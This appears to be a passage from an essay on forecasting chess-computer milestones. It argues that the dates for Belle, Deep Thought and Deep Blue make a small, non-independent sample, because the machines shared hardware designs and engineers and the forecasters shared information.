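The three dates are also a very small sample for judging forecasting methods, because they are not independent. All three machines relied on special hardware for alpha-beta search, and Hsu based his first chip on Belle's design. He and Campbell worked on both Deep Thought and Deep Blue. Faster or slower improvement in chip technology would probably have moved all three dates in the same direction. The forecasters also knew one another and looked at the same ratings, so their 17 forecasts contain less information than 17 independent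 ones would.
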